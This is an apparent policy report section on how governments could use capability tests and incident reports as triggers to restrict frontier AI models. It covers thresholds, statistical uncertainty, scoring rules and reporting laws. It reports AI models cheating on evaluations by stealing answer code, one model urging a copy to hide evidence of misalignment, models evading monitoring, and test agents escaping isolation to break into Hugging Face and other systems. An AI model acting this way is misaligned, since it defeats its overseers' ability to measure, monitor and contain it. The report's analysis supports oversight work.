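A law could adopt the companies' choice of domains fairly easily. Biology, cyberattack and automated AI research are the dangers that companies have thought about most, and legislators could use OpenAI's criteria to decide whether to add another. A government could also use OpenAI's distinction between capabilities that require safeguards before release and those that require them during development. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the Chinese yellow lines would provide the lower response level that WHO's emergency committee lacked in January 2020. The testing methods are also useful, especially the rule that testers remove a model's refusals and treat its score as a lower bound on its capability, but the tests have limits that the wording of a law cannot fix.

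If OpenAI's internal automated monitoring reports that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A government could usefully write the same default into a trigger, so that an unresolved result would delay a release for a short, fixed time.

Letting the developer decide whether its model has crossed a threshold would not work in a government framework. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that went against its own interest, but objects that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Even an honest company has a product to release and investors to answer to. The developer can still run most of the tests, because it knows the model best, but someone else should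 be able to repeat them and certify the result.

A government also couldn't let companies amend the thresholds on their own. Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of those changes were probably improvements. A regulator would need to revise its thresholds too, but it could publish a proposal, hear objections and apply the old version until the new one took effect. California's frontier AI law doesn't solve this problem. Stelling and colleagues explain that it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the basic requirements of laws in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework remains a company policy.

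AI companies now want some safety requirements to come from outside the company. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits on November 30, 2026. Developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does.

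OpenAI wants to measure progress towards these limits partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts two serious weaknesses in this measure. The values are hard to compare between companies, and they miss improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and any enforcer would first need a measurement it could repeat itself.

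## Capability evaluations as triggers for government action

A government that acts on test scores has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold and how much error to accept. Companies can use judgement when a result is unclear, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they could no longer rule out a capability. A regulator that restricts a product because of a score will probably have to defend the score in court. Today's tests can support such decisions, but many results are too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

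### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure and give each a different job.

| Threshold | What officials measure | What it misses | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic operations that went into training the model | Better algorithms; abilities that users or developers add after training | Choosing which models to examine |
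| Capability | What the model can do in tests | How many people would misuse it, whether they could get access, and how well society is prepared | Triggering safeguards or a pause |
| Estimated risk | How likely a harm is and how severe it would be | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable | Helping to decide where capability thresholds belong |

EU law uses compute as a first filter, treating a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Exceeding the threshold doesn't block a model's release. Koessler and colleagues agree with this approach because they think compute is too indirect a measure of danger for regulators to use it to decide whether a model may be released.

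*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a compute ceiling as the trigger for a pause, because tests find only the dangers that someone thought to test for, while a ceiling also covers unknown ones. That is an advantage, but a fixed ceiling allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over three years later. The paper therefore proposes lowering the ceiling whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The ceiling would still depend on evaluations, but these would measure general ability, which is easier to test than a specific dangerous skill.

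Risk thresholds are common in older industries. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar limit for AI would directly specify how much danger society accepts, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it. But there are few past incidents to base risk estimates on, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk estimates to help set them.

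More recent work has tried to make the estimates usable. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting models by expected harm, with measures attached to each tier. They would use numbers where possible and carefully chosen scenarios elsewhere, with capability tests as the last resort. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempt the calculation for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, then compare the totals with and without AI. They start from about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, but the estimate they borrow ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other inputs themselves.

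On these figures, keeping the extra harm from a capable model below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. Anterola and colleagues call the result illustrative, and their proposed trigger doesn't depend on it. They found too little evidence in biology to propose any number. Two years after Koessler's paper, risk estimates can still inform the choice of a capability threshold but can't replace the threshold itself.

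Regulators who measure added risk also need a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two options in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer can compare each model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with whatever is already available. The second method allows "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross the threshold but together add a great deal. A fixed baseline avoids this, though a company that keeps to one could fall behind less careful competitors.

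### Deriving the safety buffer

A trigger has to fire early enough for the restriction to take effect before models become dangerous. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the right alert level follows from the delay:

alert level = dangerous level × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

One way to measure a model's capability is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose that models become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, that the horizon doubles every four months, and that the government needs six months to get from a test to a working restriction. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in those six months, so the alert that starts the process should be set at about 14 hours.

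| Time from test to restriction | Alert level if capability doubles every 4 months | Alert level if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 hours | 37 hours |
| 6 months | 14 hours | 24 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | 14 hours |

A government that can act within a month can leave many more models unrestricted than one that needs a year. Developers who dislike low thresholds therefore have some reason to want officials to have prepared orders and clear legal powers.

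The doubling time is harder to control and can change quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. In the example above, a regulator who assumed a doubling time of eight months would set the alert at 24 hours. If the true figure were four months, models would reach 40 hours three months after the alert, with the restriction only half ready.

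The delay also includes the time between a model crossing the alert level and its next test. If tests are three months apart, a model that crosses just after one can go unnoticed until the next. The total delay would then be up to nine months, and the alert level would have to drop to about eight hours. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's policy required new tests after every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends testing at fixed intervals as well as after increases in compute, and reporting immediately whenever a listed capability appears.

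The formula assumes steady growth, but models are released one at a time. A single new model could raise the level from ten hours to more than 40, and the alert would then give no warning. The dangerous level is also a judgement, and doubling it doubles the alert level.

### Ten runs of a simulated attack

Even a well-placed threshold needs a test that can show whether a model has crossed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one of the best available. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", a model attacks a company's network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten runs and completing 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a later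 version finished in six of ten.

Suppose a law restricted any model that could finish the attack more than half the time. Ten runs of each version are too few to tell whether either has crossed that line, because both 95% intervals for the true success rate include 50%. The interval is about 7% to 65% for the earlier version, which succeeded in three runs, and 26% to 88% for the later one, which succeeded in six.

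Ten runs clearly show that a model's success rate is above 50% only if nine or ten succeed, and below 50% only if one or none does. A model that kept finishing 60% of its runs would need about 110 runs to show that its true rate was above half. The ten runs of each version don't establish that the later one is better, although Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers it much stronger.

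The law therefore has to state which end of the interval counts. If the government must show that the lower end is above 50%, neither version triggers the restriction. If the developer must show that the upper end is below 50%, both versions trigger it. In this example, the rule about uncertainty matters more than whether the model finished three runs or six.

Anterola and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting their lowest threshold at zero. Their trigger is met when the lower end of the interval for a model's success rate is above zero, given a fixed number of runs and a fixed budget. In practice, one finished run is enough, so GPT-5.5 would meet it whether it finished two runs or three, a point on which sources disagree. A threshold of zero is much harder to dispute than one of 50%, because no model had finished the attack before 2026. The trigger can still miss a capable model,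 since one that fails all ten runs could have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

The simulated network has no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. More runs on the same network would reduce only random error. To find out, testers would need several networks with different defences.

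### Three scores for one model

An evaluation's result can also depend on how testers score it. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted work with hidden exploits that revealed the tests it had to pass.

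METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

With an alert at 14 hours and a danger level at 40, the same model is either below the alert or well past the danger level, depending on the scoring rule. Each rule has some justification. Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair, because the model hasn't done the task. But finding hidden code is close to the skill that a cyber regulator worries about, so scoring it as a failure may understate the danger. Leaving the runs out avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

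A law should fix the scoring rule before the test, because a developer who had seen the results would prefer the 11.3-hour figure. It could also require further tests when reasonable scoring rules put a model on opposite sides of the threshold. METR did something similar informally when it looked at other test scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks.

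Intervals can be wide even when cheating isn't the cause. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that range spans about nine months of progress. Its upper end is more than twice the estimate, so if a measurement near 14 hours were equally uncertain, a cautious regulator would have to act on an estimate of about 6.5 hours to be reasonably sure that the true value hadn't passed 14. Caputo and colleagues take this approach. They want buffers to match the measurement error in each field and to grow with the severity of the possible harm. Larger buffers also catch more harmless models, so better measurement would benefit developers too.

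OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A government that wants to use such tests as triggers needs the same access and the freedom to publish without the company's approval.

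### Biology tests and a trial with novices

The question-and-answer tests common in biology are an indirect measure of what a person could do in a laboratory with a model's help. The research group Active Site measured this more directly in a randomized trial with models from mid-2025. It gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

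In the trial, four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The trial found no sign that the models helped novices through the whole process. Around the same time, developers were adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent because they couldn't rule out such help.

The trial makes it more plausible that the proxy tests had raised a false alarm, but it was too small to prove it. So few participants succeeded that the true effect of AI could be anywhere from a drop of about nine percentage points in the success rate to a rise of six, and a six-point rise would nearly double the success rate of the group without AI. The models have also improved since the trial, and a determined attacker could spend longer on the work than a volunteer would.

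Trials like this are too slow to serve as triggers, because developers release better models before the results are in. They are more useful for checking the proxies. If a regulator repeated the trial every year, it could compare the results with the models' test scores and learn which scores predict real help in the laboratory. It could also learn more from each trial by measuring progress on separate steps, since more people complete a single step than the whole task. Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a threshold for biology largely because so little evidence of this kind exists.

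### False alarms and the cost of restriction

How sure a government should be before it restricts a model depends on what the restriction costs and how much harm it prevents. Write p for the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe, L for the loss, s for the share of that loss the restriction would avert, and C for the cost of the restriction. On average, the restriction saves p × L × s, so it is worth imposing when

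p > C ÷ (L × s)

Suppose the loss would be $100 billion. Limiting the release to vetted users costs $2 billion and averts half of the loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the loss exceeds 4%. Barring the release completely costs another $18 billion and averts another 40% of the loss, so the extra step is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 45%. These figures are invented, but the same method would show how much more evidence each stronger measure needs.

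The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends partly on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged models are dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 27%.

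A probability of 27% justifies limiting the release to vetted users, but not barring it. The regulator can impose that limit at once and order a second test. If the second test is independent and has the same error rates, another positive result raises the probability to about 87%, which justifies barring the release. A negative result lowers it to just under 4%, which no longer justifies the limit, so the regulator can also use this calculation to decide when to lift restrictions.

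Requiring two positive results before the strongest measure would also increase the share of dangerous models missed from 10% to about 19%. The tests also have to be independent. If two teams use the same tasks and prompts, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second result will add much less than calculated. It would be better for a different team to run the second test with a different method.

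The conclusions depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the required probability falls to 0.4% for limiting access and 4.5% for barring release. A single positive test would then be enough to bar a model's release. If 2% of models are dangerous, the government should limit access to every frontier model before testing any of them. This is one argument for restricting AI without waiting for a trigger. But nobody knows the loss or the share of dangerous models, and modest changes in these guesses can reverse the answer.

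Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and missed alarms as a value judgment, and recommend a wider margin of safety when the harm would be severe and irreversible. Some regulators go further and accept large accidents less readily than multiplying probability by harm would imply. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million for an accident that kills 100, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. An AI regulator that took the same view would act at lower probabilities than the multiplication implies.

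### Scores that understate a model

A test can miss a dangerous capability because the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. AISI stopped each run of its attack simulation at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A model that fails every run under a low limit might therefore succeed under a higher one, and a wealthy attacker could pay for the extra tokens.

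The best available remedy is to write a minimum budget and a standard set of tools into the rule, and to test at several budgets. If the score levels off as the budget grows, it is probably close to what the model can do. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the regulator should treat it as a lower bound and use a larger buffer. New tools can also make a model more dangerous after its release. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar older models, so that testers can try a new technique on one model from each group instead of repeating every test.

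The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws its evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed a related tendency outside tests. In the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. Testers can look for such behaviour in the model's written reasoning, and METR credits OpenAI with not training the model to make that reasoning look better, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. The reasoning still isn't fully reliable, as Astra's ability to evade monitoring showed. Testers can also train the model further on the task or compare its scores with what the company's staff get it to do every day. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test.

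A model that recognises a test may behave better without scoring worse on skills, so recognition affects tests of conduct most. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. If later models misbehave less during tests, they may be safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR says it could become more concerned in that case, and that tests before release can't settle the question without deep access to the company's internal systems. Evaluators therefore need records of how the model behaves when employees use it for ordinary work. Until they have such access, a regulator shouldn't lift a restriction based only on good behaviour in tests.

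Tests stop being informative when models become too good at them. AISI uses hacking exercises in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. About a year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the newest models had also exhausted AISI's attack simulations. Anterola and colleagues reject one public hacking benchmark because the best models already score about 93% on it. They prefer a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, on which the best score they found was about 20%.

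Once models score near the top of a test, it can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but it can't rule out that the model has passed a higher one. AISI is therefore building simulations with active defenders and real-time responses. A law can let the regulator replace an exhausted test and require a harder one to be ready before models approach the top of the old one. Keeping the tasks secret, as the planned classified US cyber benchmark would, helps keep the answers out of training data. If models reach the top of the new tests too, the regulator will have to rely more on other evidence, including what models have already done outside testing.

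## Incidents and near misses as triggers

Unlike a capability test, an incident shows what a model did to real systems or people with the safeguards it had at the time. A government that acts on incidents doesn't have to convert a test score into a level of danger, and it may catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Incidents also reveal failures that no capability score would, such as a test network that engineers wrongly believed was sealed. But a government can act on an incident only if someone notices it and reports it.

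California and the European Union already require developers to report certain incidents, but these duties are only a form of monitoring. Legislators who want incidents to trigger restrictions would probably start from the same definitions of an incident, so it matters which events those definitions cover.

### The legal definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an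 act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

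A theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable if it causes even one injury, but a theft that injures no one isn't reportable, even if a hostile government now has the model.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable models can follow to comply with the Act, adds deadlines.

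| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Later reports | Optional | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days afterwards |
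| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Near misses | No duty | A reason to update the model's risk report, but no separate notice |

The Code applies the five-day deadline to cyberattacks and to stolen weights, including weights that a model copies out by itself, but the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity. The Code also states that the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict, so a developer could argue that a break-in that seriously harmed nobody isn't a serious incident. The drafters clearly wanted such break-ins reported, but the Act would need a clearer definition of a serious incident before one could trigger a restriction.

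### Escalate, alert or discard

Gomez and colleagues, who borrowed the idea of an "always notify" list from WHO, built a fuller procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Restricting a model is a different decision, but a national regulator would have to ask much the same questions. Assessors take them in order:

1. Was AI a cause? If not, they discard the incident.
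2. Does existing law exclude this kind of use, as it may for the armed forces? If so, they discard it.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave secure storage, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, they escalate at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, they assess the group as a whole.
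5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? If the harm is also severe, they escalate. A milder incident that concerns several countries leads to an alert.
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others? This is a separate ground for escalation.
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? If so, they issue an alert. They discard whatever remains.

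Escalation means governments coordinate a response, while an alert leads only to shared information or technical support. Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked espionage with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
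| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The researchers designed the procedure, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the exercise can reveal problems but can't show that the procedure is reliable. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, depended on the assessors' own sense that the harm was severe. Both passed the severity question once the assessors had grouped the individual cases, but neither met the scale's description of level 4 in any category of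 harm.

The ricin case also suggests a flaw in the order of the questions. Because the question about causation comes first, a suspected weapons plot is screened out while investigators are still finding out whether the suspects used a model. Issuing an alert in such cases until the answer is known would impose little burden.

### Four faults in the existing rules

The same exercise exposed weaknesses in the Californian and European laws, which mostly require confirmed harm. A developer may notice that someone has stolen its weights or obtained weapons advice, but any injuries happen later and elsewhere, so it may never learn of them. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that reports of such events will typically come only after the harm has spread. The only trigger they found in SB 53 that didn't require confirmed harm was the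 clause on deception. Their paper quotes a version of the weight-theft clause that also counts property damage, but that version comes from the law's whistleblower rules, and the one that governs developers' reports is narrower.

The laws also assess each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One such image might count as moderate harm, but thousands an hour are clearly worse. European financial rules deal with this problem by making firms add together computer failures that share a root cause.

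Some legal terms are too vague to apply under time pressure. To recognise an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. The Commission has drafted guidance on some other terms. Under the draft, serious harm to health would include a temporary impairment of a body function, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But another law firm, Freshfields, points out that the draft doesn't address the separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

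California's thresholds are much easier to test, but they exclude a wide range of smaller incidents. A breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented distress would fall far below them. The European financial rules use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

The last fault is that incident triggers don't suit continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. An incident trigger would fire either permanently or never, depending on whether the law counted this situation as an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger for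 AI would be an unusual rise in the rate of harm. This could bring some slow harms into an escalation framework, but only once developers agree on what to count and publish figures continuously.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported. The models were running with reduced safeguards because the test environment was supposed to be isolated. Their agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

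IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names suggested a link to hacking tests. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

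Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI says it discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so the victim knew of the attack before the developer did.

No clause of SB 53 clearly applied. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody had been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest, because the agents got round OpenAI's controls and the test they were in was for hacking rather than deception. But escaping from a test isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could also dispute whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The EU Code's five-day rule for cyberattacks would have given a developer in OpenAI's position until July 25 to report. In Gomez and colleagues' flowchart, the loss of control would have led to escalation at the third question, before anyone had estimated the damage.

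Governments responded slowly and imposed no restrictions. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition. He wants a court to make the company change how it tests models. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

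California is also reconsidering the definition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. In November his expert panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents.

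### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As at Hugging Face, the known harm was far below SB 53's figures. The deception clause seems even less applicable, because the models may not have needed to get round any controls if the test setup left a path to real systems. The EU Code's five-day rule could apply here too, but the five days would start when Anthropic realised that its models were involved, possibly long after the break-in.

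After an incident that began with a poorly isolated test, Anthropic sensibly halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Withdrawing the models from customers would have been far more disruptive and would not have fixed the test environment. An incident trigger therefore works best if officials can first order a short halt to similar tests, then decide on any longer restriction once they know the cause.

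California's complaint against OpenAI lists Australian government websites among the systems that the company's agents allegedly reached. Australia learned that a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, had been accessed only months after the event. Whether such access meets a legal definition depends on what the agents did. Reading patients' records, unlike opening a login page, could breach the privacy rights that the EU definition covers, at least if the patients were in the EU. SB 53 would require a report of either act only if it formed part of a much larger harm or involved deceiving the developer.

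Neither system would have ensured that Australia heard about it. California's emergency office may forward reports to state authorities and the US federal government, and developers send EU reports to EU and national authorities. AI developers have no cross-border reporting duty like the one WHO members have for outbreaks. In the flowchart, an incident that concerns several countries would produce at least an alert.

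### The training pauses

The strongest restrictions after these events were ones companies placed on themselves. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks in August, partly in response to the Hugging Face breach.

On September 20 an agent escaped its test environment again, during a training run, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until staff intervened. A default like OpenAI's half-hour limit on unresolved alarms would have ended the run much sooner.

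OpenAI then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training.) The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the September escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

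A developer can react to a near miss within weeks, even when no reporting law clearly covers it. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as a reason to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, and a rival with the same problem could have carried on.

### Late incidents and early near misses

Incident-based triggers can easily come too late. The catastrophe clause in SB 53 applies only after a disaster happens, and with an engineered virus the first reportable event might be the epidemic itself. One reply is that small failures usually come before large ones. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". So did the legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The breach did limited damage, but it showed that a leading developer's test environment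 couldn't contain its agents, before a similar escape reached a hospital or power grid.

Near misses are most useful as triggers for loss of control and for cyberattacks by agents. Agents that escape from tests leave traces, and there have been dozens of cases to learn from. But someone who tries and fails to make a biological weapon will hide the attempt, and the developer may see only an ambiguous conversation. For biological weapons, governments will therefore have to rely more on capability tests, despite their weaknesses.

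Near misses can serve as early warnings only if developers report them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires them to, although aviation authorities have long investigated near misses without assigning blame. Under the EU's voluntary Code, a near miss is a reason to update the model's risk report. The developer must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, but may take a "reasonable amount of time" to write it.

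The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Nearly any software fault might fit that description, so developers have a lot of room to decide what to report. A list of observable events would be easier to apply. It could include a model reaching a computer outside the developer's authority, copying its own weights or switching off its monitoring. Most of these events should lead only to a report and perhaps a short halt to similar tests. If each one stopped a company's releases, officials would soon be under pressure to ignore them.

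### Reports that depend on the developer

Gomez and colleagues observe that developers can usually see the early stages of an incident better than anyone else, and have the least reason to report them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Bonta adds that the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

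A trigger based on the number of reported incidents can restrict the wrong company. Suppose one developer has 10 escapes in a year and, because it monitors well, detects and reports eight. Another has 20 but detects and reports only four. A rule that restricts any developer with five or more reports would restrict the first company and leave the second alone, although the second has twice as many escapes.

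SB 53 gives companies only a weak financial reason to report incidents. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. The public can't easily check compliance because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

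Other people can supply some of what developers leave out. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents. The law's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor's panel wants to extend them to contractors and former employees. Government inspectors inside the companies, like those at nuclear plants, could compare the reports with internal logs. None of these sources would reliably reveal an escape that did no visible damage and that the developer's monitoring missed.

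Regulators also have to decide how far to protect companies that report honestly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. California is using what OpenAI told its investigators against the company. That may be justified if OpenAI ignored earlier escapes, as Bonta alleges, but it gives other developers a reason to say less. Full immunity isn't compatible with an incident trigger, because a serious report has to be able to lead to a restriction. A regulator could still promise not to fine developers for incidents they report on time, while keeping the power to halt the activity that caused them.

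## Response levels and what each needs in order to work

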